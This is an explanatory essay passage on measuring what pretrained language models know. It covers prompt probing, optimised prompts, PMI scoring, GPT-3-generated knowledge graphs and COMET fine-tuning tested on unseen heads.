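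Liu and colleagues leave open how the larger models overcame the bias. Their word counts include a colour only when it comes directly before the object's name, and the pretraining text may describe a banana's colour at greater length elsewhere. The word "most" in the prompt may also have helped, if writers who say "most bananas" tend to go on to mention the normal colour. Either way, the information was available in text, and a large enough model could use it without seeing a banana. This doesn't show that GPT-2 XL had the same information but couldn't express it. The smaller models may not have learned the colours.

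### Asking a current model

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can state. An assistant from 2026 has little trouble with plain commonsense questions like these. Without examples to copy, it will say that bananas are yellow or list half a dozen reasons why someone might not be able to adopt a cat.

An assistant's success doesn't settle what pretraining alone achieved, however, because developers also fine-tune assistants extensively to answer questions and follow instructions. On the interface reading, that training could account for much of the improvement. The closest modern equivalent of the GPT-2 XL experiment would be to take a current model before any fine-tuning, prompt it with "PersonX adopts a cat is hindered by", and then ask it the same thing in natural English. Reusing the old benchmark questions would be less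 informative, because many have been online for years and may be in the pretraining text along with their answers.

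## The same weights with different prompts

Changing a prompt does not change a model's parameters. If a model fails to state a fact after one prompt but states it after another, the fact came from either the parameters or the new prompt. The less the new prompt reveals about the fact, the stronger the evidence that the parameters already encoded it.

In the cleanest comparison of this kind, Da and colleagues placed three completed tuples for the same relation before each question and averaged the results over five sets of examples. The table also gives BLEU-1, which measures how much the words in a model's answers overlap with those in the graph's tails.

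| Model | Acceptance rate, no examples | Acceptance rate, three examples | BLEU-1, no examples | BLEU-1, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36.6% | 37.5% | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3 | 39.9% | 71.7% | 14.3 | 29.9 |

The examples contained very little of the knowledge being tested. One that Da and colleagues print reads "Something you might do while design software is determine deliverables", and the next two, in the same broken grammar, concern scuba diving and a ball game. They show what sort of phrase should come next, but contain nothing about baking a cake or any other new head. When asked what could hinder "PersonX takes it to the vet", GPT-3 answered that PersonX doesn't know where the vet is. Three examples of other obstacles are unlikely to have supplied that answer, so most of GPT-3's 32-point gain probably came from its parameters.

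Copying stock answers from the examples, such as having no time, seems unlikely to explain GPT-3's gain, because GPT-2 XL could have copied them too and its acceptance rate rose by less than a point. Copying also led the raters to reject some of GPT-3's answers. For example, when asked what someone who wants to learn to sing would want next, it generated "to learn how to play an instrument", which largely repeats the question.

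GPT-2 XL's result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the facts or may be bad at inferring the question from three examples. The examples raised its BLEU-1 score by half, so they brought its wording closer to the human answers, but they didn't make many more of its own answers true. That points slightly towards missing facts, although a model can pick up the usual length and vocabulary of an answer without inferring the relation. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on three examples per relation raised its rate only to 40.1%, which fits either explanation. The comparison therefore supports a claim about what GPT-3 encodes but leaves the question open for GPT-2 XL.

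### Searching for better wordings

Another way to change a prompt is to reword the question. Most research on rewording has used the encyclopaedic part of LAMA, whose 41 relations from Wikidata include birthplaces, religions and employers. The results apply to commonsense knowledge only by analogy.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected new prompt wordings by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact and keeping the words that link them. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to pick the best wording for each relation, or to learn how much weight to give each wording when combining predictions from several.

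BERT-base got 31.1% of the facts right with the original handwritten prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompt per relation and 39.6% with a weighted combination. Changing one word in a prompt about players' positions, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

If a fact counted as known whenever any of the wordings produced the right answer, the score rose to 52.6%. Calderon and colleagues use a similar rule for encoding, requiring only one successful context, but they restrict which contexts count. Without such a restriction, the rule overstates what a model knows, because different wordings lead it to give different common answers, and with about 40 wordings some of those answers will be right by luck.

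Jiang and colleagues also reported a stricter score that shows how much common answers affect the results. It averages the accuracy for each distinct answer, so a model gets little credit for always saying "French" when asked for someone's native language. Always giving the most common answer earns 2.2% on this score, compared with 22.0% on the ordinary one. BERT-base scored 22.8% on the stricter score with the handwritten prompts and no higher with the best single prompts, which had raised its ordinary score by three points. The weighted combination still helped, but it raised the stricter score by about 4 points, compared with 8.5 on the ordinary one.

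Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let a program write the prompts. For each relation, the program starts with a subject, five or seven placeholder tokens and a blank for the answer. It then improves the placeholders one at a time, using up to 1,000 known facts that don't appear in the test:

1. It estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much putting that token in the chosen position would raise the probability of the right answers.
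2. It keeps the *k* most promising tokens and tries each of them in the actual prompt.
3. It keeps the prompt that gives the right answers the highest probability, and repeats the process.

The estimate in the first step makes the search affordable. Running the model once for every token would take far too long, so the program ranks all of them with a single gradient:

candidates = top-*k* over *w* of [ e(w) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

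Here x is the current prompt, y is the right answer and e(w) is the model's vector for token *w*. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the vector at the chosen position would most increase the log-probability of y. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction score highest.

The resulting prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. But few of the prompts resemble English. For the position someone plays on a team, the program produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Shin and colleagues had barred the program from using proper nouns or any token that was a correct answer in the training facts, but "striker" and "baseman" still come close to suggesting the answer.

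Wording continued to matter for later models. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that, in tests of five models on 120 tasks, adapting the wording could bring median gains of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for LLaMA 3 8B. Those figures are for tasks in general, so they provide little evidence about stored facts. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models on encyclopaedic facts, using many prompts per fact, and concluded that the models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals.

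### Prompts that supply the answer

The main objection to these searches is that they use hundreds of facts about a relation and can store what those facts have in common in the optimised prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this is a problem. Researchers had assumed it was harmless, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

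In the data, the answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the items about continents and "French" for 60% of those about native languages. Other answers can be guessed from the subject's name, such as BMW as the maker of the BMW M Coupe. A simple classifier that used only the words in the subject's name, and had no pretraining, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

To find out whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random parameters. This copy had not been trained on any text, so any correct answers must have come from the optimisation. Their method, OptiPrompt, is more flexible than AutoPrompt because it searches for arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens. It scored 50.8% with the pretrained BERT-base and 19.9% with the random copy. The 19.9% came mostly from prompts that made the random copy give the most common answer for each relation.

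Zhong and colleagues found that AutoPrompt exploits common answers when it has a pretrained model to work with, even though it scored 0.0% with the random copy. For six relations, its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One prompt, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test, whatever position that person had held. The random copy is therefore a useful control but can understate the problem, because a prompt can easily trigger the word "bishop" only in a model that has already learned it.

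Zhong and colleagues then divided the test facts into two groups. The easy group contains every fact that the simple classifier or a BERT with some or all of its parameters randomised got right after training on the same kind of data. The hard group contains the rest, about two-thirds of the facts.

| Source of the prompts | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
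| Jiang and colleagues | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts is 27 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of the new knowledge it seemed to find in BERT was probably guesswork. OptiPrompt still leads by almost 9 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that a prompt can bring out something the parameters hold. But Zhong and colleagues point out that the hard facts may contain patterns their classifiers missed, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Conversely, BERT may well encode some of the easy facts, even though a classifier could guess them.

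The facts about religion show both effects. BERT got 0.6% of them right with the handwritten prompt, "is affiliated with the ... religion", and 59.8% with a prompt from Jiang and colleagues' collection. Some of this improvement seems to come from guessing, since always naming the most common religion would have scored 53.7%. But accuracy also rose from 1.4% to 35.6% on the hard facts, where that guess is always wrong, so BERT did have information about people's religions that the handwritten prompt had failed to bring out.

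Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested for guesswork using a new dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA but an equal number of facts for each possible answer. With the same handwritten prompts, BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA but 16.5% on the new dataset. Its five most frequent answers per relation still made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the facts. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, so that the prompt read "[blank] was born in [blank]", the distribution of the model's answers stayed much the same in more than half of the relations.

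They also found that a prompt could score well even if it described the wrong relation. When the task was to name the place where someone worked, BERT was right 40.3% of the time with the prompt "was born in" and 11.0% with "used to work in". The first prompt happened to make BERT favour the cities that were most common among the correct answers.

Part of the study is relevant to GPT-3's gain from three examples. Cao and colleagues added examples to BERT's prompts and found that the examples mostly helped it recognize what type of answer to give, such as a city. Among answers of the right type, the correct one rose or fell in BERT's ranking more or less at random.

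The interface reading would predict roughly this for the examples. They convey the type of answer, and the parameters have to provide the content. BERT-large often seems to have lacked the content or been unable to retrieve it. GPT-3 had enough to satisfy raters over 70% of the time, but its test was easier in one respect, because the raters accepted any plausible answer. A useful control would pair GPT-3's answers with the wrong heads and measure how many the raters still accept. If they accepted nearly as many, most of the gain would come from giving the right type of answer.

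### Scoring statements instead of generating them

A researcher can avoid optimised prompts by using the model to score the plausibility of a finished statement. Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, scored commonsense tuples this way, using two pretrained models without fine-tuning.

The method first turns a tuple, such as (ferret, AtLocation, pet store), into a natural sentence. A handwritten template gives "You are likely to find ferret in pet store", and a program produces variants by adding articles, changing verb forms and making nouns plural. A small GPT-2 model then scores the variants, and the method keeps the most probable one, ideally "You are likely to find a ferret in the pet store". Choosing among variants matters because fixed grammar rules make mistakes, such as writing that a star is in "an outer space".

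BERT-large then estimates how much the head raises the probability of the tail. This is pointwise mutual information, which Hoffmann and colleagues also used to score answers, applied to a tuple with head *h*, relation *r* and tail *t*:

PMI(t, h | r) = log p(t | h, r) − log p(t | r)

For a tail of two words, the method hides both, fills in the one BERT gives the higher probability, and then uses BERT to get the probability of the other. Suppose BERT gives "store" a probability of 0.10 and then "pet" 0.20. The tail's probability is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The method repeats this with "ferret" hidden as well. If the two probabilities are now 0.05 and 0.02, the tail's probability is 0.001. The tail is 20 times as probable with the head visible as with it hidden, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0.

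Now suppose that "house" has a probability of 0.05 with "ferret" visible and 0.10 with it hidden. "House" is a more probable ending than "pet store", but its PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.7, because "ferret" halves its probability. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The full method also multiplies the first term by an adjustable weight and averages the result with a second score, computed by predicting the head from the tail.

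Feldman and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 tuples. Half came from ConceptNet, and half were fakes made by replacing one part of a real tuple at random. The method had to sort them without using any labels. Its F1 score, which falls if it misses real tuples or accepts fakes, was 78.8. Three systems trained on 100,000 ConceptNet tuples scored between 79.4 and 89.2.

The wording alone made a difference of 10 points. Joining the parts of the tuple, as in "ferret at location pet store", gave an F1 of 68.8, and a single template without grammatical corrections gave 72.2. BERT's parameters were the same each time, and the real and fake tuples went through the same templates, so the better wording couldn't have revealed which tuples were real. This makes the result easier to interpret than the gains from optimised prompts. However, it supports a more modest conclusion, because random replacement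 often pairs unrelated things. BERT could reject many of the fakes by knowing which words belong together, without knowing how a ferret is related to a pet store.

A second test used candidate tuples extracted from Wikipedia. Two people rated each system's 100 highest-scoring tuples from 0 to 4. The PMI method averaged 3.00 and the trained systems between 2.50 and 2.61, so the trained systems' advantage did not carry over to new material. Feldman and colleagues used these same ratings to choose the weight in the formula, which makes their result look somewhat better than it should. Wording again affected the ratings, but better grammar did not always improve them. The crude joined-up version averaged 2.95, while a single template with fixed grammar rules averaged 2.56.

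### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

Millière and Rathkopf's example of judging grammar suggests that comparing probabilities is a better test than asking a model for its opinion. The evidence for commonsense is less clear-cut. *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) reports results from both approaches for Flan-T5, a model Google fine-tuned to follow instructions. The first approach compares the probabilities of the possible answers. In the second, a program turns each question and answer into a statement, the model is asked whether the statement is plausible, and the tester compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

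| Benchmark | Comparing the answers' probabilities | Asking whether each statement is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| WinoGrande | 72.9% | 84.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| PIQA | 82.0% | 83.9% |

Asking the model gave the better score on five of the seven benchmarks that have scores for both approaches, with an 18-point lead on Social IQa. Some of the gains may have come from rewriting the questions as statements. Flan-T5's training in answering questions probably also made it better at saying yes or no, so a base model (one with pretraining only) might do worse. But the gaps are too large to treat either approach as the default measure of what a model encodes.

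In the same collection of results, GPT-4 scores 40.0% on HellaSwag and the older GPT-3.5 scores 70.4%. GPT-4 probably did not encode so much less about everyday events, and the gap more likely comes from how the testers got answers from each model.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* found that instruction training harmed the recall of encyclopaedic facts. A low score from an assistant may therefore understate what its base model can recall.

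### A knowledge graph written by GPT-3

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of prompting for commonsense, in which GPT-3 wrote a whole knowledge graph. The largest version of GPT-3 first generated 165,000 everyday events, such as "X learns to type fast". Curie, the second-largest version, then wrote ten tails for each event under each of seven relations. Every prompt contained ten examples written by people.

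The prompts were much better than those of the zero-shot tests. West and colleagues numbered the examples, replaced "X" with ordinary names and worded each relation so that the answer would follow naturally. To ask what an event requires, for instance, they ended the prompt with "Prerequisites: For this to happen," and GPT-3 completed the sentence. They report that each choice improved the output.

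Removing duplicates left 6.46 million tuples, over a million of them hindrances. One example is that X can't sing a song if X can't remember the lyrics. Raters accepted 78.5% of a sample, compared with 86.8% of similar tuples written by people. The examples in the prompts came from pools of about 100 cases, so the prompts can't have contained more than a tiny fraction of the output.

The same prompts also worked with much smaller models. Raters accepted 72.0% of the tuples from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 71.7% of those from an 11-billion-parameter T5. So a model didn't need GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to have whatever GPT-2 XL lacked. These figures aren't directly comparable with Da and colleagues' results, because they cover only seven relations and the models generated their own events.

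To filter the tuples, West and colleagues then had workers judge 10,000 of them. They used 8,000 of these judgments to train a classifier, called a critic, to predict whether people would accept a tuple. Removing the 20% of tuples with the lowest critic scores raised the acceptance rate to 88.4%. The strictest filter raised it to 96.4% but kept only 2.5 million tuples.

The filter only deleted tuples, so it added no facts. By the raters' figures, the full graph held about 5.1 million acceptable tuples and the strictly filtered one about 2.4 million, so the critic discarded more than half of the acceptable tuples along with nearly all of the unacceptable ones. The 96.4% therefore measures GPT-3 and the critic together, and because the critic's contribution came from human judgments, the relevant figure for what GPT-3 encodes is 78.5%.

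West and colleagues also tried filtering the tuples with GPT-3 alone, ranking them by the probability it gave them, but this separated good from bad much less well than the critic did. They didn't report trying PMI, which corrects for common phrases and might have done better. Still, a model can evidently write many true statements even when its raw probabilities are a poor guide to which of its statements are false.

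The critic also provides some evidence that GPT-3 did not succeed mostly through stock answers, meaning tails that suit any event. West and colleagues trained versions of the critic that saw only part of each tuple, and measured how well each ranked acceptable tuples above unacceptable ones. A random ranking scored 79.3, a critic that saw only the tail scored 81.9, one that saw only the event scored 86.2, and the full critic scored 94.0. If GPT-3 had relied mostly on stock answers, the tail-only critic should have scored much higher. Some failures came from odd events, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath", and others from a mismatch between event and tail, as when X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.

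Finally, West and colleagues used the tuples to train GPT-2 XL, which had gained less than a point from three examples in Da and colleagues' test. On new events from ATOMIC 2020, raters accepted 78.4% of its answers after training on the unfiltered graph and 87.5% after training on the strictly filtered one. On the same events, GPT-3 scored 73.3% and GPT-2 XL without this training scored 45.1%. Because the training used millions of tuples, these scores cannot separate what GPT-2 XL had already encoded from what it learned from GPT-3.

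## Training on a knowledge graph and testing on unseen entities

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a fact it states only after fine-tuning could have come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples. Hwang and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing fine-tuned models only on heads absent from the examples. Whether this works depends on what a model can learn from tuples about other heads.

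### How COMET learns

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built the first COMET model from GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2. They trained it on tuples such as (take a nap, Causes, have energy).

1. **Input.** The model receives the head and the relation as one sequence of tokens. For ConceptNet, the relation is in ordinary words. For ATOMIC, it is a new symbol that starts with random values, so the model has to learn from the tuples what the symbol means.
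2. **Target.** The model has to produce the tail, "have energy".
3. **Loss.** The loss is high if the model gives the tail's tokens a low probability.
4. **Update.** The training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, then moves on to more tuples.

The loss for a tuple with head *h*, relation *r* and tail tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is:

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | h, r, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

In an invented example, the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 and then "energy" a probability of 0.1. The whole tail has a probability of 0.02, and the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.6. The loss covers only the tail, so the model isn't trained to predict the head.

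After training, the model receives a head and a relation and generates the tail one token at a time. Raters accepted 77.5% of the answers COMET generated with greedy decoding for ATOMIC's test events, compared with 86.2% of the tuples written by people.

Some of COMET's answers about ConceptNet clearly drew on pretraining. Its only training tuple about mangoes was that they are used for salsa, yet it answered that a mango is a fruit. The same network without pretraining answered that a mango is a spice, which is a reasonable guess from the salsa tuple. The training tuples about doves covered birds and flying, but COMET answered that a dove is a symbol of purity. A version that represented each relation with a new symbol instead of ordinary words answered that a dove is a symbol of "submarine". Both versions had the same pretraining, so the wording of the relation helped COMET produce the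 association with purity.

### The results on unseen heads

In the ConceptNet test that Bosselut and colleagues used, a head could appear in both the training and the test tuples, as "mango" did. Hwang and colleagues prevented this by splitting each graph so that all the tuples with a given head were in the same set. For ATOMIC 2020, they used 1.08 million tuples for training, 152,000 for testing, and the rest for checking progress during development.

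They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and BART. BART has 406 million parameters, about a quarter as many as GPT-2 XL, and was pretrained to restore damaged text. The table gives acceptance rates for the same kind of test as in the zero-shot experiments, with 5,000 test prompts and greedy decoding for the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on ATOMIC 2020 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
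| GPT-2 XL, zero-shot | Yes | No | 36.6% |
| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | Yes | No | 73.0% |
| COMET built on GPT-2 XL | Yes | Yes | 72.5% |
| COMET built on BART | Yes | Yes | 84.5% |
| BART without pretraining | No | Yes | 54.9% |

Hwang and colleagues highlight a gain of 47.9 percentage points, but this compares two different underlying models, COMET built on BART and zero-shot GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL itself gave a gain of 35.9 points. West and colleagues later found almost the same gain on seven of the relations, with fine-tuning on ATOMIC 2020 raising GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate from 45.1% to 81.5%.

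The other 12 points are the difference between two fine-tuned models, BART and GPT-2 XL, and could have several causes. BART's pretraining text was about four times as large as GPT-2 XL's. Hwang and colleagues also tried several training settings for BART, but report only one for GPT-2 XL. So the 12 points don't measure how much more commonsense knowledge BART encoded.

Mixing the two models also affects the finding that fine-tuning helps more on ATOMIC than on ConceptNet, which Hwang and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining teaches less of what ATOMIC contains. For GPT-2 XL alone, the gains are nearly equal, at 25.8 points on ATOMIC and 24.2 on ConceptNet, and only the gain on ATOMIC 2020 stands out.

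The largest change was on HinderedBy, where zero-shot GPT-2 XL had an acceptance rate of 1.3% and COMET built on BART had one of 85%. The zero-shot model mostly failed to offer obstacles at all, so much of this difference probably comes from learning what kind of answer the relation calls for. The fine-tuned models did produce sensible obstacles. When the event was PersonX accepting PersonY's apology, COMET built on BART gave the obstacle that PersonX is too angry. The version built on GPT-2 XL gave the obstacle that PersonX is stubborn, which could also stop PersonX from doing many other things.

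### The argument for the interface reading

Hwang and colleagues' reasoning can be set out in steps. They leave the fourth one unstated.

1. No head in the test set appears in the fine-tuning tuples.
2. So what the model knows about a test head comes from pretraining.
3. After fine-tuning, the model gives acceptable tails for most test heads.
4. A model needs to know facts about a head to give it an acceptable tail.
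5. So the model already encoded those facts, and fine-tuning may have taught it an interface for stating them.

The argument would explain why fine-tuned models do well on so many heads they were never trained on. Step 3 is the result in the table, but the other steps are less certain.

### How new is an unseen head?

Step 1 is true, but a head in ATOMIC is usually a whole event, and different events can share most of their words. To reduce this overlap between sets, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, kept events in the same set if their first two content words matched. ATOMIC 2020 preserves that division. "X adopts a cat" and "X adopts a dog" share only the first content word, so one can still be in the training set and the other in the test set.

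That weakens step 2. During fine-tuning, a model can learn about adoption from the dog tuples and about cats from tuples in which X feeds a cat or takes one to the vet. The head "X adopts a cat" is then new only as a combination, and the model's knowledge of it doesn't come from pretraining alone.

Some evidence suggests that COMET does much worse when test prompts are less like the training tuples. In *TransOMCS*, Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) tested a COMET trained on ConceptNet. At least four of five raters found its answer plausible for 90% of prompts from the usual test set, but for only 47% when the researchers took heads from a different source and paired them with relations at random. The drop probably exaggerates the problem, because random pairing produces questions with no sensible answer, such as what a spoon desires, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new prompts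 also contained more rare words.

### A network that has read only tuples

The most direct test of step 2 is Hwang and colleagues' control, the BART network without pretraining. Its training included no books or web pages, so everything it could use about an unseen head came from tuples about other heads. Raters accepted 54.9% of the tails it generated.

Step 2 is therefore false as a general claim. The tuple-trained network's acceptance rate is also 18 points above that of zero-shot GPT-2 XL, which was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text. This is probably because the tuple-trained network had learned what kind of answer each relation requires, which GPT-2 XL had to infer from an awkward prompt, and not because it had more knowledge of the world. This supports the interface reading, because it shows how much the acceptance rate depends on understanding the question.

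The comparison with the pretrained BART is more informative. Pretraining raised the acceptance rate by 29.6 points, so for at least that share of the prompts, the pretrained model gave an acceptable tail where the network without pretraining did not, despite its training on a million tuples.

Some of it was ordinary English, which the other network had to learn from the tuples. But knowing what words mean includes knowing some commonsense facts, so it would be wrong to subtract all of this. Someone who knows what "wrench" means, for example, already knows that a wrench is a tool for turning things.

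The remaining 54.9% shows how much a network can learn from the graph, but BART might have encoded many of the same facts before fine-tuning. The scores can't be divided neatly between pretraining and the graph. As a rough check, GPT-2 XL's 36.6% from pretraining alone and BART's 54.9% from the tuples alone add up to more than either model reached with both. So pretraining's share of COMET's acceptable answers could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all of them.

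Results for pretrained BART without fine-tuning would help, but Hwang and colleagues did not report them, and BART's pretraining task makes it awkward to prompt for a whole tail. It would also help to know how the network without pretraining did on HinderedBy. If it scored 60% there, most of the jump from 1.3% to 85% would not require knowledge from pretraining.

### Tails that suit almost any head

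One way a network trained only on tuples can be right more than half the time is by learning tails that fit many heads, such as "PersonX doesn't have time". A T5 model that Da and colleagues fine-tuned gave this answer when asked what might stop PersonX from taking something to the vet, and the raters accepted it. Step 4 fails for such tails because a model can produce them without knowledge of the head.

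Bosselut and colleagues' figures suggest that such tails are common. Of the tails that the first COMET generated for ATOMIC's test events, only 9.7% were absent from the training tuples, but the share rises to 51.2% if each distinct tail is counted once. COMET must therefore have used each familiar tail at least nine times on average. In the paper's examples, X feels "happy" after moving house, and others feel "happy" when X gives birth or goes out with friends.

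A model may reuse a tail because it is correct for several heads, not because the model lacks knowledge. People are happy in many situations, and the workers who wrote ATOMIC also repeated tails. A model that generates "happy" for a birth and something else for a lost wallet must encode something about both events. Whether a model's tails fit their heads is therefore better evidence of its knowledge than how often they repeat.

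Borrowing answers from the training set doesn't seem to be enough to match a trained network. Sap and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour method that retrieves its tails this way. It scored 6.6 on BLEU-2, which measures overlap with the human tails in words and pairs of words, while the first COMET's control without pretraining scored 13.9. So a network can learn more from tuples than a list of answers to copy, although a low BLEU-2 score doesn't mean that the retrieved answers were false.

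A cleaner test would pair COMET's answers with the wrong heads, as in the control proposed for GPT-3. Running the same test on the network without pretraining would show whether its 54.9% came mainly from stock answers.

### Other estimates of what pretraining adds

Pretraining made a smaller difference in the first COMET's own controls. On ATOMIC, raters accepted 56.5% of its tails with pretraining and 49.5% without. These rates are lower than the 77.5% for greedy decoding because they include ten candidate answers per prompt, many of them weak. Pretraining helped on all nine relations, by 2 to 12 points. It may have made a bigger difference for BART partly because BART is a larger model with twice as many layers.

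On ConceptNet, raters accepted 91.7% of the tuples from the pretrained network and 83.5% of those from the network without pretraining, a gap of only 8 points. This test allowed heads from the training set, so the networks could copy tuples they had seen, which narrowed the gap. About 64% of the tuples from the network without pretraining already appeared in its training data, compared with 41% of those from the pretrained one. If the raters accepted every copied tuple, they accepted about 54% of the new tuples from the network without pretraining and 86% of those from the pretrained one. If they accepted 92% of the copies, roughly the rate at which people accept ConceptNet's own tuples, the figures would be about 68% and 91%. Under either assumption, pretraining made a much larger difference to the acceptance rate for new tuples than to the overall rate.

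After training on a tenth of ATOMIC's training tuples, the pretrained model scored 12.7 on BLEU-2, almost as high as the network without pretraining, which scored 13.2 after training on all of them. This is hard to explain if the pretrained model had to learn every fact from the graph. Pretraining may have supplied the facts themselves, or it may have made them easier to learn.

### Stored facts and derived facts

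The second possibility, which Da and colleagues describe as a rival to the interface reading, is that pretraining merely gave the model a good starting point from which to generalise. On this view, the model encoded that cats have fur, that fur triggers allergies and that adopted pets live in people's homes, but not that an allergy can stop someone adopting a cat. It then learned from the fine-tuning tuples to infer obstacles by combining such facts.

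*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) shows that models can do something like this. Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned models on invented relations, which they made by taking a real relation, such as which continent a place is in, and replacing each answer with a random label. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". The training prompts presented the labels as part of an invented novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. The models learned that Paris has the crab but were never told that the labels stood for continents. Mehri and Schütze then tested whether the models would also give the crab to Munich, which was not in the training examples.

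The models succeeded on new subjects for many relations, and how well they did depended on how they represented the original relation. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal state at the subject's name. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success on the new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The probe's accuracy was a better predictor of success than the model's ability to state the original fact.

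No pretraining text could have linked Munich to the crab, because the researchers chose the labels at random. A correct answer about an unseen entity therefore doesn't show that the model had stored that answer, so step 5 doesn't follow even if the earlier steps are true. But to choose the crab, the model must have stored some information during pretraining that groups Munich with Paris.

Most of these relations are not commonsense ones, and matching places to animal labels is simpler than finding an obstacle to adopting a cat. Still, ATOMIC if anything gives a model more useful information than the experiment does, because the experiment's labels are arbitrary, while a tuple about dogs and allergies gives a sensible hint about cats.

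The opposite kind of test uses facts that a model can't work out from other facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used the official identifiers of biological terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Learning one identifier barely helps a model predict another. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 terms and tested it on others. Of the 379 unseen terms the model had got wrong before fine-tuning, it got about 22 (5.8%) right at some point during 20 passes through the training data.

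A model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit number, so those identifiers almost certainly came from pretraining. Terms were also more likely to be among the 5.8% if the original model had sometimes produced the right identifier in 50 samples. Training on some facts brought out others that the model already held, as the interface reading predicts. The 5.8% figure is only weak evidence that fine-tuning is bad at this, because the model may have held few other identifiers.

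Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model directly on 800 medical terms and their identifiers. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn an identifier that it had sometimes produced before this training, and 11.4 passes to learn one that it hadn't. So learning speed can reveal traces of a fact that ordinary prompting misses.

Most commonsense facts lie between these two cases. A model can often infer an obstacle from more general knowledge, but some associations, such as the one between doves and purity, are conventions that must have appeared in its training data. The interface reading is more convincing for conventions. For obstacles, success on unseen heads is good evidence that pretraining supplied relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that it supplied the particular fact.

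### Why a noisy graph did not help

If fine-tuning only teaches a model how to state what it knows, a graph full of mistakes might work almost as well as an accurate one. Comparing TransOMCS with ConceptNet can test this, since the two have nearly the same relations but TransOMCS's tuples are much less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues built it automatically. They began with about 207,000 ConceptNet tuples and 37.9 million automatically parsed text fragments. When a fragment contained both the head and the tail of a known tuple, their program recorded the grammatical link between them. It kept the most promising links for each relation, then treated every pair of words joined by one of those links as a new tuple.

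Grammar does not reliably indicate some of these relations. *ASER* (2021), a paper on the collection of fragments, lists a few of the rules. One treated the subject of a verb as capable of whatever the verb described. It turned a fragment like "human have something" into the tuple (human, CapableOf, have), which omits the verb's object. Another rule treated one noun in a compound as the location of the other. This would be correct for "kitchen table" but wrong for "coffee table", where it would give coffee as the table's location.

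Before training on TransOMCS, Hwang and colleagues removed the tuples with the lowest confidence scores, which left 5.4 million for training, five times as many as in ATOMIC 2020. The table shows how the fine-tuned models did on unseen heads from each graph.

| Knowledge graph | GPT-2 XL, zero-shot | COMET built on GPT-2 XL | COMET built on BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
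| ATOMIC | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% |
| ConceptNet | 50.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| TransOMCS | 28.7% | 26.9% | 23.8% |

Training on TransOMCS slightly lowered the acceptance rate. The models became much better at producing the graph's own tails, which are often wrong. The BLEU-1 score for overlap with those tails rose from 2.8 for zero-shot GPT-2 XL to 30.1 after fine-tuning, and BART reached 35.1.

This counts against the simplest version of the interface reading, in which the examples teach only a format. These models learned the format from millions of examples and still did not state more true facts, so the content of the examples mattered too.

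It may still be true that fine-tuning examples teach a model which of the many things it could say count as good answers. Fine-tuning rewards a model for imitating its examples, including the bad ones. If the examples list "have" as something a human is capable of, the model learns to give fragments like "have", even if it also encodes that humans can sing. On this view, TransOMCS taught models to treat such fragments as good answers.

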